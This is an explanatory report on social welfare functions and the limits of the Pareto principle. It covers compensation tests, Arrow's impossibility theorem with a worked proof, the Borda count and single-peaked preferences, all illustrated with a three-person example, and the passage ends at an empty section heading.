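# Social welfare functions and the limits of the Pareto principle

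## What a social welfare function is

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the preferences of many people into one ranking of the situations their society could be in. The idea is used in welfare economics, which studies whether one policy or arrangement is better than another, and in social choice theory, which studies methods of collective decision such as voting. If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking should put the preferred option higher. This is the Pareto principle, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), and most social welfare functions start from it. But people seldom agree on everything, and most of the difficulty is in ranking the options they disagree about.

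Suppose three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, must choose one of four policies. Ann ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, D, A, and Cal ranks them C, D, A, B. Each has a different favourite, but the group needs a single ranking of all four policies, not just a winner. The American economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, explained why in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). He pictured a chooser who compares all conceivable alternatives two at a time, before knowing which will be available, and then takes the highest-ranked one available. If the group ranks A first but finds it too expensive, it can move to the next policy on its list instead of starting again.

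### Terms and a running example

The ranking orders social states. A social state is a complete description of one option open to the group, such as a policy with all its consequences. Arrow's description covers how much of each commodity each person has, how much each person works, where every productive resource goes, and the extent of collective activities such as municipal services, diplomacy and putting up statues. So A stands for a policy and all its consequences for Ann, Ben and Cal.

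A preference ordering is one person's ranking of all the social states, with ties allowed. Arrow defines it with the relation xRy, which means that the person considers x at least as good as y. The person strictly prefers x to y if xRy holds but yRx does not, and is indifferent between them if both hold. For any two states x and y, at least one of xRy and yRx must hold, so every pair is ranked. If xRy and yRz, then xRz must also hold, so strict preferences cannot form a cycle.

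This definition lets people rank alternatives on any grounds. Ben may put A last because of what A does to him, or because he thinks it unfair to Cal. Arrow calls rankings "tastes" when they reflect only a person's own consumption and "values" when they also reflect the person's wider standards, and he thinks the line between the two is blurred. He acknowledges the common feeling that some preferences are none of a person's business and should not count, but he insists that deciding which ones to exclude is itself a value judgement. His example is a man who dislikes factory smoke on his land and also detests the existence of heathens in Central Africa. The two attitudes look the same formally, so anyone who wants to count the first and ignore the second has to defend that choice on ethical grounds.

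A profile is a list of preference orderings, one for each person who counts. Four options allow 75 different orderings, ties included, so three people can produce 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 profiles. Ann, Ben and Cal have one of them:

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ranking | A B C D | B C D A | C D A B |

The numbers are utilities, and for now they only represent the rankings. Utilities represent a person's ordering if x's number is at least as high as y's exactly when the person ranks x at least as high as y. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. Ann's 12, 6, 3, 2 could become 4, 3, 2, 1 or 1,000, 6, 3, 2 without changing her ranking of the policies. On this reading, it means nothing that Ann's 12 is larger than Ben's 7, or that her numbers fall by 6 between A and B but by only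 1 between C and D. Some methods of building a social ranking use more than the order of each person's numbers, and anyone who uses them should explain what the extra information means.

In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou complained that some of his colleagues used "utility" both for the satisfaction people get from a thing and for how strongly they desire it. The two can differ, since people sometimes want things badly and then get little satisfaction from them. Pigou kept the word for satisfaction. A utility that merely represents an ordering is neither satisfaction nor strength of desire, so it is worth checking which of the three an author means when they do arithmetic with utilities.

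### From summed utility to rankings

Economists once assumed that utilities could be compared and added across people. Pigou worked in the utilitarian tradition of Jeremy Bentham, and Suzumura (2016), in *Pigou’s “Old” Welfare Economics, Hicks’s Farewell to Welfarism, and Sen’s Non-Consequentialist Economics*, gives the usual summary of his programme: choose the feasible state x for which u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x) is largest. (Suzumura doubts that the formula does justice to Pigou, who was more interested in practical improvements to a defective economy than in a blueprint for the best one.) The sum makes sense only if a unit of Ann's utility is worth the same as a unit of Ben's, and Lionel Robbins attacked that assumption in 1932. His claim was narrower than its reputation suggests. On Suzumura's reading, Robbins denied that such comparisons have an objective validity which every observer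 must accept, but he did not deny that people make them or tell economists to stop. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), Robbins himself described the practical implications of his difference with Roy Harrod as "very slender". But his criticism unsettled the profession, and Paul Samuelson later recalled, in a passage that Suzumura quotes, that economists of the time felt "naked in a cold world". By the end of the 1930s they were looking for foundations that used each person's own ranking and did not compare utility between people. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed approving a change if the winners could compensate the losers. The other proposal was the social welfare function.

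### Two senses of the term

The term goes back to Abram Bergson's article *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1938), which he published under his original surname, Burk. Samuelson took up the idea in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), and economists have since spoken of the Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function. In *Bergsonian welfare economics* (1981), Samuelson dates the whole subject from Bergson's article.

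A social welfare function assigns a number E(x) to every social state x, and a higher number means a better state. Only the order of the numbers matters. E expresses some evaluator's value judgements. In the 1947 passage that Suzumura reproduces, Samuelson allows the evaluator to be a benevolent despot, a complete egotist, a misanthrope or God. He requires only that the evaluator can say of any two states which is better, or that they are equally good, and that these judgements never form a cycle. Bergson wrote in 1976 that an economist may start from any values, but that the resulting advice will hardly be relevant unless the officials in charge hold those values or plausibly could.

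So far nothing connects E with what Ann, Ben and Cal want. The connection comes when the evaluator accepts that two states are equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them. The value of E then depends on a state only through its place in each person's own ranking, and one can write

E(x) = W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)),

where each U is a person's utility and W is the evaluator's way of combining them. If the evaluator also holds that a state is better when someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, W must rise with each person's utility. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, stress that for Bergson and Samuelson the utilities in this formula were a mere convenience. Square all of Ann's numbers, for example, to get 144, 36, 9 and 4. They represent the same ranking as before. An evaluator who now takes the square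 root of Ann's number before combining it with Ben's and Cal's will arrive at exactly the old E, and no social judgement changes.

An evaluator can judge who should get what without comparing people's utilities, by comparing something else. Samuelson sketched an example in 1977, nearly forty years after Bergson's article, and Fleurbaey and Mongin turn a similar one into a formula. Several people divide a fixed stock of goods. Each person's bundle is measured by the fraction of the whole stock that he or she would consider exactly as good, and the allocation's score is the smallest of these fractions. If Ann regards her bundle as equal to 40 per cent of the stock and Ben regards his as equal to 55 per cent, the score is 40 per cent. An allocation with fractions of 45 and 48 per cent scores 45 and is therefore better. The calculation uses each person's indifference between bundles of goods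 and requires no assumption about whose pleasure is greater. Ranking allocations this way is still a strongly egalitarian ethical position, because the score depends only on the person with the smallest fraction, and an evaluator has to argue for it. The general notion of a social welfare function contains little until someone specifies a formula like this one. Fleurbaey and Mongin, who defend Bergson and Samuelson against their critics, concede that the original function was useless for policy decisions because neither man specified its shape beyond the Pareto principle.

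Arrow used the same name for a different object. His social welfare function is a process or rule that assigns a social ordering to each set of individual orderings it accepts. A Bergson–Samuelson evaluator can rank four policies based on the preferences Ann, Ben and Cal actually have. An Arrow function that accepts every profile must assign a ranking to all 421,875 of them, including the one in which Ben's preferences change to match Ann's and the one in which all three people are indifferent among the policies. In practice the function is a procedure, such as a method of counting ranked ballots. Arrow did allow the function to leave out profiles that could not arise, if something is known in advance about how people form their preferences.

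Arrow wanted a social welfare function to give a ranking even for preferences that nobody holds because people usually look for a procedure, such as an electoral law, before they know what the preferences will be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains. The entry adds that other possible preferences can matter even when the actual ones are known. For example, someone constructing the function who suspects mistakes in the data will want to see whether the social ranking would change if one person really preferred option A to option D. Arrow also pointed to a limiting case, a function that gives the same social ranking whatever people prefer. This function treats the social good as independent of what people want, and he associated it with Plato.

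Economists disagree about how far apart the two senses are. Arrow thought the formal difference not too important, and described his own function as in effect a method for choosing which function of Bergson's type to apply. Samuelson, in *Abram Bergson*, a memoir of his friend, calls Bergson's function a "quite different animal" and blames confusion between the two for Bergson's never having won a Nobel prize. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, both camps put too much weight on the number of profiles. Bergson's evaluator could also write down a ranking for any profile, but the ranking for one profile need not be related to the ranking for another. The disagreement has practical consequences mainly because Arrow's impossibility theorem relies on a relation of that kind. Where the distinction matters, this report uses "in Arrow's sense" for a rule that gives one social ranking for each profile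 it accepts. A rule that takes people's utility numbers instead of their rankings is called a social welfare functional.

### The decisions a builder has to take

Anyone who constructs or judges a social ranking faces six decisions. It helps to take them in order, because the earlier ones restrict the later ones. For instance, someone who decides to use only individuals' rankings cannot later add up utilities.

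1. Who counts. Those whose preferences enter the profile have standing. This choice can do most of the work before any formula comes in: without Cal, the other two agree that B is better than C and C better than D, and the only open question is where to put A.

2. What unanimity settles. With Cal included, all three put C above D, and they agree on none of the other five pairs. The builder has to decide whether agreement is always a sufficient reason for a social preference, and what to do about the five pairs where it is missing.

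3. What information about people to use. The rule may take in rankings alone. Or it may also take in how strongly people feel or how well off they are, in which case somebody must explain what it means to set Ann's 12 under policy A against Ben's 1.

4. Which formula to apply. Two people who accept every number in the table as comparable can still disagree about whether to add the numbers up or to look first to whoever is worst off.

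5. How to handle risk. Policies rarely have one certain result. If a policy might lead to A and might lead to B, the builder can go by how Ann, Ben and Cal value that gamble in advance, or by how good each of the two outcomes would be for the group, and the answers need not coincide.

6. Whether anything besides welfare counts. Welfarism is the view that the social ranking depends on people's utilities and on nothing else. Someone who rejects it may prefer one state to another even though Ann, Ben and Cal each have the same utility in both, perhaps because one of the two came about through a broken promise.

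## What unanimous preference settles

Ann, Ben and Cal all rank policy C above policy D, and almost anyone building a social ranking for them would do the same. Economists state the principle behind this in three versions that treat indifferent people differently. Rᵢ is person i's ranking, xPᵢy means that i strictly prefers x to y, and xIᵢy means that i is indifferent between them. The same letters without a subscript refer to the social ranking.

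- Weak Pareto: if xPᵢy for every person i, then xPy. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, x is socially better.
- Strong Pareto: if xRᵢy for every person i, and xPⱼy for at least one person j, then xPy. If nobody prefers y to x and at least one person prefers x, x is socially better.
- Pareto indifference: if xIᵢy for every person i, then xIy. If everyone is indifferent between x and y, they are socially equally good.

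Weak Pareto applies only when everyone wants x more than y. A society that chose y anyway would overrule all its members, and it is hard to say for whose sake. Boadway and Bruce (1984) call the principle a weak value judgement, meaning a broadly accepted one. Their example of a strong, or controversial, judgement is the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which holds that inequalities are just if and only if they benefit the worst-off household.

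Strong Pareto covers more cases than weak Pareto. Oskar Lange, in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1942), ordered lists of numbers in the same way, counting one list as greater than another if at least one entry is greater and none is less. Suppose a variant of C gives Ann, Ben and Cal utilities of 2, 4 and 6, while D gives them 2, 3 and 5. Ann is now indifferent, so weak Pareto does not apply, but strong Pareto still ranks the variant above D. Ann's ordering would already reflect any resentment of the others' gains, so if she minded them she would not be indifferent.

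Pareto indifference rules out some rankings that weak and strong Pareto allow, even though it looks like the safest of the three because it applies only when nobody cares which option is chosen. Strong Pareto implies weak Pareto, but a rule could satisfy both and still rank x above y when everyone is indifferent between them, perhaps because y involves a broken promise.

### One pair in six

Four policies make six pairs, and the three people divide over them as follows.

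| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Ann, Cal | Ben |
| A and C | Ann | Ben, Cal |
| A and D | Ann | Ben, Cal |
| B and C | Ann, Ben | Cal |
| B and D | Ann, Ben | Cal |
| C and D | Ann, Ben, Cal | nobody |

Unanimity settles only the last pair. Nobody is indifferent between any two policies, so weak and strong Pareto give the same result.

A state is Pareto optimal when no available state is better for someone and worse for nobody. (Some authors use the weaker condition that no available state is better for everyone, which makes no difference here.) A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, because each is somebody's outright favourite and any move away from it makes that person worse off. Likewise, in any group, if one person has a single favourite among the available states, that state is Pareto optimal however much everyone else detests it. A dictator with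 a clear favourite therefore always picks a Pareto optimal state.

D is not optimal, because C is better for all three. A and B are optimal, but that does not by itself make them better than D. Ben and Cal both prefer D to A, and the Pareto principle leaves that pair unranked. Hicks (1939), in a footnote to *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, made the general point that a society starting from an arrangement that is not optimal can reach some optima without harming anyone, but can reach many others only by making someone worse off. C is the only optimum that the society can reach from D without harming anyone.

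So the Pareto ranking is incomplete. It meets one of Arrow's two conditions on an ordering, since it never produces a cycle, but it fails the other, which requires every pair to be either ranked or tied. Unranked pairs can't be treated as ties. If they were, A would tie with both C and D, so C would have to tie with D, but everyone prefers C to D.

Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) describe the Pareto ranking as the comparisons on which a whole family of social welfare functions agree. Any evaluator whose formula rises with each person's utility will put C above D. Of the 75 possible rankings of the four policies, the Pareto principle therefore rules out the 44 that do not put C strictly above D. The builder still has to choose among the other 31, some of which put A first and some last.

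### How quickly agreement disappears

Ann, Ben and Cal do not disagree unusually often. Suppose n people rank two options independently, and each is equally likely to prefer either. They all prefer the first with probability (1/2)ⁿ and all prefer the second with the same probability, so they agree with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or 2¹⁻ⁿ. That is 25 per cent for three people, 0.2 per cent for ten and less than one in 500 million for thirty. Three people ranking four policies at random would therefore agree on an average of 1.5 of the six pairs, compared with one for Ann, Ben and Cal.

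This calculation illustrates how fast unanimity vanishes, but it doesn't estimate how often real groups agree, because people's preferences are correlated. Nearly everyone prefers clean water to contaminated water, and even a group of a million may be unanimous about it. But correlation can also make agreement less likely. If selfish people are dividing a fixed sum of money and every division uses all of it, giving one person more means giving someone else less, so they will never unanimously prefer one division to another.

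Economic policy is often closer to the second case. Hicks observed that under private enterprise any ordinary change of policy alters prices, which benefits people on one side of the market and harms those on the other. On his account, no simple economic reform can satisfy the Pareto principle unless somebody pays the losers.

### Markets and the choice among optima

A voluntary exchange between two people is a small case of unanimity, since each expects to gain from it. The two fundamental theorems of welfare economics extend the idea to a whole economy. The first theorem is that the market outcome is Pareto optimal if all people and firms are selfish and take market prices as given, and prices have adjusted until supply equals demand for every good. Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, lists the usual exceptions: externalities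 (effects on other people that no price covers, such as factory smoke), public goods, economies of scale and imperfect information. The second theorem is that, under stricter conditions, competitive markets can reach almost any Pareto optimum if the government first makes suitable lump-sum transfers (payments that do not depend on how people behave). The optimum that the market reaches therefore depends on what people own when trading starts.

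*Welfare Economics*, Allan Feldman's 1987 entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, gives a short proof of the first theorem for the simplest case, an economy of firms without consumers. Suppose the firms' production plans were not optimal. Then other feasible plans would yield more of some output or use less of some input, with everything else the same. If all prices are positive, those plans would be worth more in total at market prices, so at least one firm would earn a higher profit. This contradicts the assumption that each firm had already chosen its most profitable plan. The proof makes no assumption about who owns the firms.

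Feldman considers the neglect of distribution the most fundamental objection to the first theorem. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had already raised it against Pareto. According to *The Paretian System*, an online history of the subject on the HET Website, Wicksell pointed out that there are infinitely many Pareto optima, and that the one a competitive market reaches need not be the best for society. Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, gave the objection its best-known form in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). An economy can be Pareto optimal while some people live in luxury and others are close to starvation, as long as nobody can help the starving without reducing the pleasures of the rich. "Optimal" is misleading here because it means only that no unanimous improvement is left.

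### A change with losers

Moving from A to C would please Ben and Cal and displease Ann, so the Pareto principle does not rank the two policies. This does not imply that the move would be wrong, though people sometimes take it that way. If the lack of a ranking ruled out moving from A to C, it would also rule out moving from C to A, and the group would have to keep whichever policy it started with. Every person would then have a veto over departures from the status quo. Such a veto might be defensible, for example as a right not to be harmed without consent, but it needs its own argument.

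Arrow saw no reason to consider only changes that injure nobody, "unless the status quo is to be sanctified on ethical grounds". The abolition of slavery made slaveholders worse off in their own judgment, so the Pareto principle neither recommends nor condemns it. Hicks may have encouraged the belief that the principle condemns changes with losers by calling a change without losers a "permitted reorganisation". He meant only that economists could not count other changes as gains in efficiency without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

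### Compensation tests

In 1938 Roy Harrod used the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on imported grain, to challenge those who rejected comparisons between one person's loss and another's gain. Economists had long supported the laws' repeal in 1846, which hurt landlords and helped people who bought bread. HET Website summarises Harrod's argument that if nobody may make such comparisons, economists cannot recommend this reform or almost any other.

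Kaldor replied the following year that no weighing was necessary, because it was enough to show that the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Whether they should actually pay was a separate question. Hicks welcomed the idea as a way to judge an economy without a common measure of satisfaction. He compared the task to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Averaging their readings requires choosing weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set of weights to another, equal weights included. A compensation test avoids this choice because it doesn't use an average.

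Hicks soon added a test of his own, which starts from what the losers could offer. Let y be the present state and x the proposed one. In Suzumura's formal statement:

- x passes Kaldor's test against y if some redistribution starting from x would reach a state that is Pareto superior to y, meaning better for someone and worse for nobody.
- x passes Hicks's test against y if no redistribution starting from y would reach a state that is Pareto superior to x. In other words, the losers could not bribe the winners to give up the change and still be better off than if it went ahead.

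Both tests use only each person's own ranking. Neither requires that anyone makes a payment.

Cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to judge projects such as roads and dams, is a compensation test in money. Suppose Ann would pay up to £900 for a new road, while Ben would need £300 to put up with the noise and Cal would need £400. Ann could pay them the full £700 and still be £200 better off, so the road passes. Hicks applied the same reasoning to closing a firm. He counted the loss as the compensation customers would need for losing its product, plus the compensation its producers would need for earning less elsewhere. He then compared this loss with what the same labour and materials would add in other uses. He insisted that this calculation does not involve measuring utility or comparing it between people.

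Adding pounds still treats a pound as equally important whoever gains or loses it. In 1950 Ian Little, a critic of the new tests, illustrated the problem with an example that Feldman repeats. A change makes the richest man in England £1,000,000,000 richer and each of the million poorest people £900 poorer. The losses total £900 million, so the rich man could repay everyone and keep £100 million, and the change passes even if he pays nothing. Some analysts respond by multiplying gains and losses by distributional weights, but choosing the weights requires the comparisons between people that Kaldor had hoped to avoid.

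Hicks wrote that economic progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims", and he recommended that economists consider each reform together with a scheme for compensating those it harmed. But he denied that the losers should always be compensated, because whether to compensate them is a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict. He also noted that compensation has its own costs. If the taxes needed to collect Ann's £700 did £250 of damage elsewhere, the £200 surplus from the road would be gone. Hicks therefore expected that economists would have to reject many reforms with small gains.

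### Reversals and cycles

Besides the objections about fairness and cost, the tests have a logical fault, which Tibor Scitovsky discovered in 1941. Suppose there are only two people, Ann and Ben, and two states, x and y. From each state, they could reach one other combination of utilities by redistributing goods. Ann's utility is listed first.

| State | Utilities as it stands | Utilities after redistribution |
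|---|---|---|
| x | (4, 2) | (3, 5) |
| y | (2, 4) | (5, 3) |

In y, Ann has 2 and Ben has 4. Moving to x, where Ann has 4 and Ben has 2, benefits Ann and harms Ben. But redistribution in x could produce (3, 5), which both prefer to (2, 4), so the move passes Kaldor's test. The move from x back to y also passes, because redistribution in y could produce (5, 3), which both prefer to (4, 2). An adviser who followed the test would therefore recommend moving from y to x and then moving back.

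The argument does not depend on the scale of measurement, because it uses only the order of each person's own numbers. The figures would fit a case in which x produces mostly goods that Ben likes but leaves most of them with Ann, while y produces mostly goods that Ann likes but leaves them with Ben. Each state looks better than the other when we imagine its goods going to the person who likes them.

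The loop arises only if the compensation is never paid. If Ann and Ben move from y to x and really redistribute, they arrive at (3, 5). Neither combination available in y is better for both of them, so moving back fails the test. When compensation is paid, every step leaves someone better off and nobody worse off, so a sequence of steps can never return to its starting point. However, Blaug notes that actual payment allows strategic bargaining between winners and losers. Ben benefits from exaggerating his loss, and Ann from understating her gain.

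Scitovsky proposed that a change should pass both Kaldor's test and Hicks's. This prevents two-way reversals, because if y passes Kaldor's test against x, then x fails Hicks's test against y. In the example, neither state passes the double test, so the pair is unranked again. But Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, showed that the double test is not transitive. One state can pass against a second, and the second against a third, when the first does not pass against the third. The test can even produce a complete cycle, as with these three states.

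| State | Utilities as it stands | Utilities after redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| p | (2, 7) | (7, 2) |
| q | (4, 4) | (3, 8) |
| r | (6, 1) | (5, 6) |

Redistribution in q could reach (3, 8), which is better for both people than p's (2, 7), and nothing available in p is better for both than q's (4, 4). So q passes both tests against p. Similarly, r passes both against q, because redistribution in r could reach (5, 6), which is better for both than (4, 4), and nothing available in q is better for both than r's (6, 1). But p also passes both against r, because redistribution in p could reach (7, 2), which is better for both than (6, 1), and nothing available in r is better for both than (2, 7). The double test therefore ranks q above p, r above q and p above r.

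Samuelson suggested a stricter test in 1950. Under it, x is better than y only if, however the people in y shared out what they had, redistribution in x could make all of them better off. This test is transitive but very demanding, because it cannot rank two states when each would be better for some distributions and worse for others. Suzumura adds that it can contradict the ordinary Pareto principle when the two are combined.

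Even without reversals and cycles, compensation tests would leave the largest disagreements unresolved. If two Pareto optimal states divide the same goods differently, the winners from a move between them could compensate the losers only by giving back everything they had gained, so no compensation test ranks the two states. This led Little to propose that a change should pass the double test and also not make the distribution of welfare worse. Feldman reports that Little conceded that what counts as worse is a value judgment.

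### Whether gains even out

In 1941 Hicks defended reforms that leave their losers uncompensated. A person who loses from one reform may gain from the next, and according to HET Website's account of his argument, even the early losers should end up ahead if society applies the compensation test consistently for long enough. The argument is serious when decisions are small and numerous. Nobody wants to negotiate payments over every bus stop, and each resident might reasonably prefer a town that always builds where the total benefit is greatest.

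Little answered that nothing guarantees the later gains. The strength of the defence depends on how the gains and losses are spread. If a hundred reforms each give one of three people £5 and cost the other two £2 each, every reform passes, because the £5 gain exceeds the total loss of £4. If the winner is random each time, each person can expect to gain about £33 overall, but still has about a 15 per cent chance of a net loss. If Ann wins every time, she gains £500, and Ben and Cal lose £200 each.

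When the test measures gains and losses in money, we have reason to expect something nearer the second pattern. Rich people can pay more for what they want, so projects that suit them pass more easily, and each gain lets them pay more next time. Later reforms also can't do much for someone who loses a farm or dies before they arrive. The defence works best for many small decisions whose winners vary, and it offers little to a group that expects to lose repeatedly.

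The compensation school had a more modest reply, which HET Website considers perhaps its best: the tests show what is economically possible, and policy-makers must decide by their own values whether to make a change and whether to compensate the losers. On this view, a change that passes Kaldor's test could be combined with suitable payments into a package that nobody would oppose. Unanimity supports that package but not the reform alone, and it does not determine which payments to make. Arrow illustrates this with a tax on a single commodity. Abolishing the tax and redistributing income suitably could make everyone better off, but many different redistributions would do so. The people affected will disagree about which to adopt, so society needs some way of choosing among them before it can act.

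## Building a social ranking from individual rankings alone

Ann, Ben and Cal agree on only one pair of policies, so they need a way to rank the other five pairs. The obvious method is to vote on two policies at a time and rank the winner above the loser. Ann's ranking is A, B, C, D, Ben's is B, C, D, A, and Cal's is C, D, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. These results form a cycle, so whichever of the three policies the group chooses, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

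A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so if two of these policies go first and the winner faces the third, the third always wins. For example, if A and B go first, A wins and then loses to C. Majority votes can even lead the group to a policy that everyone likes less than the one it started with. D beats A by two to one, so a group that has C can vote to replace it with B, then B with A, and then A with D, although everyone prefers C to D.

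When three people rank three options without ties, only 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or about 6 per cent, produce a cycle. But a rule that has to work for every profile must deal with those cases too. Earlier writers had examined voting methods one by one. Arrow instead listed properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them all.

### Arrow's theorem

His conditions, in the form that is now standard, are these.

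- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always an ordering, so it covers every pair of options and is transitive, ties included.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, x is socially better.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the social ranking of x and y is the same in both.
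- Non-dictatorship: there is no dictator. A dictator is a person d such that, for every profile and every x and y, xPy whenever d strictly prefers x to y.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of people. With only two options, majority voting satisfies them all.

"Dictator" is a technical term here and does not imply power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theorem (December 2025 version) gives the example of a committee of three in which one member always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. He is always in the majority, so he meets the definition of a dictator, though he leads nobody. The term fits better when the domain is unrestricted, because a dictator must then get his way even when everyone else disagrees with him.

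Some political theorists, following William Riker, have concluded that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others reply that a good method need not satisfy all five conditions. The proof helps in judging this dispute because it shows what each condition contributes.

### The proof

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives an argument that needs no mathematics beyond careful bookkeeping. It starts with any rule that meets all the conditions except, perhaps, non-dictatorship, and identifies the rule's dictator. The argument has four steps for Ann, Ben and Cal, and a larger group only makes step 2 longer.

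1. **If everyone puts B first or last, society does too.** Some people may put B first while others put it last. Suppose that society nevertheless puts B somewhere in between, or ties it with another option. Then there are two other options, say A and C, such that A is socially at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C. Now let everyone who ranks A at or above C move C above A, leaving B where it is. Since B is at one end of each person's ranking, nobody's view of A against B or of B against C has changed. By independence, A is still socially at least as good as B, and B as C. So A is at least as good as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, and weak Pareto makes C better. This is a contradiction, so B must be first or last.

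2. **One person can move B from last to first.** Start with a profile in which all three put B last. By weak Pareto, society puts it last. Then let Ann move B to the top of her ranking, then Ben, then Cal. At the end everyone puts B first, so society does as well. By step 1, B is never in the middle along the way, so it must jump from last to first when one particular person moves it. Suppose this person is Ben.

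| Profile | Ann | Ben | Cal | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ben's move | B first | B last | B last | B last |
| After Ben's move | B first | B first | B last | B first |

3. **Ben decides between A and C.** Let Ben rank A above B and B above C. Ann keeps B first and Cal keeps it last, and they may rank A and C however they like. All three now rank A against B exactly as they did before Ben's move, when society put B last. By independence, society puts A above B. They rank B against C exactly as they did after his move, when society put B first, so society puts B above C. It must therefore put A above C. By independence again, the position of B cannot affect how society ranks A and C. So society prefers A to C whenever Ben does, whatever Ann and Cal think. The same reasoning covers every pair that does not include B.

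4. **Ben also decides the pairs that include B.** Repeat steps 2 and 3 with C in the role of B. They identify somebody who decides every pair without C, including A and B. If that person were Ann or Cal, Ben's move in step 2 could not have changed the social ranking of A and B, because neither of the others had changed theirs. So it is Ben. A similar argument covers B and C, and Ben is a dictator.

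The proof uses weak Pareto to produce the contradiction in step 1 and to fix the start and finish of step 2. Most of the rest relies on independence, which lets us carry a verdict on two options from one profile to another that looks quite different. Unrestricted domain allows us to invent the profiles, and step 1 needs a third option.

Each condition is necessary for the result. A rule that always ranks the policies in the order A, B, C, D, regardless of individual rankings, violates only weak Pareto. Majority voting violates only social ordering. Always adopting Ann's ranking violates only non-dictatorship. Anyone looking for a usable rule has to decide which condition to give up.

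### The Borda count and the irrelevant option

The best-known rule that violates only independence is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda. It gives each option one point for every option that a person ranks below it, then adds up the points from everyone.

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

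The social ranking is C, B, A, D. The rule can never produce a cycle, because it ranks options by a number. But if we remove D and count again, A, B and C tie with 3 points each. So C wins only because the menu includes D, a policy that everyone ranks below C. Including D gives each of the other options one extra point from every person who ranks that option above D, which adds one point for A, two for B and three for C.

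Arrow's condition compares two profiles over the same options, so it does not quite cover removing an option. But the Borda count also violates the condition when the options stay the same. If Ben and Cal move D to the bottom of their rankings, where Ann already has it, A, B and C get 6 points each. C loses its lead even though nobody has changed how they rank A, B and C against each other.

Someone who controls the menu can exploit this. Suppose a supporter of B proposes a slightly worse copy of it, E, which everyone ranks immediately below B. B gains three points and reaches 8. C gains only one, from Cal, and reaches 7. B now wins because of a proposal that everybody thinks inferior to it. (The same dependence on the menu matters for AI, because a common way of training systems on people's choices can rank responses much as the Borda count does.)

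### Preferences that lie along a line

Someone building a social ranking can give up unrestricted domain when some profiles will never occur. The most useful case is single-peaked preferences. Suppose that policies A, B and C differ only in how much a town spends on a park, with A spending the least, B more and C the most. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite level of spending and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Ann's ranking (A, B, C) and Ben's (B, C, A) are both single-peaked. Cal's (C, A, B) is not, because he ranks B below A even though B is closer to his favourite.

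If Cal changed his ranking to C, B, A, the cycle would disappear. B would beat A with the votes of Ben and Cal, and beat C with the votes of Ann and Ben, while C would still beat A. The social ranking would be B, C, A. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved in 1948 that majority voting always produces a ranking without cycles when preferences are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd. The median voter is the one whose favourite has as many people's favourites on one side as on the other. In a vote between that favourite and any option that spends less, the median voter and everyone who wants to spend more will support the favourite, and they are a majority. The favourite also beats any option that spends more, by the same argument. If we set this winner aside and repeat the argument for the remaining options, we get a complete ranking.

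With an even number of voters, majority voting can fail to produce an ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two voters, who rank three options as follows: C, A, B and B, C, A. Majority voting ties A with B and B with C, but both voters prefer C to A, so the result is not an ordering. Adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking solves this by making the number of voters odd. The idea comes from Hervé Moulin, who used it in 1980 to describe voting schemes that give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences.

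The rule works only for some kinds of question. Cal's original ranking is sensible for someone who thinks a mediocre park would waste money, and policies usually differ in more than one way. The problem is worst for questions of distribution. Suppose three selfish people, Ann, Ben and Cal, are dividing £100, and the possible divisions give them, in that order, £60, £40 and £0; £0, £60 and £40; or £40, £0 and £60. Ben and Cal prefer the second division to the first, Ann and Cal prefer the third to the second, and Ann and Ben prefer the first to the third. Assuming that everyone is selfish therefore narrows the domain considerably but doesn't remove the cycle. Fleurbaey and Mongin note that Arrow's theorem itself carries over to economic settings in which people care only about their own goods.

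Discussion may help where people disagree about a single question. In 2013, Christian List and colleagues published evidence that deliberation sometimes brings a group closer to single-peaked preferences. It does so by getting people to agree on what the question is, even if they still disagree about the answer.

### A weaker demand for consistency

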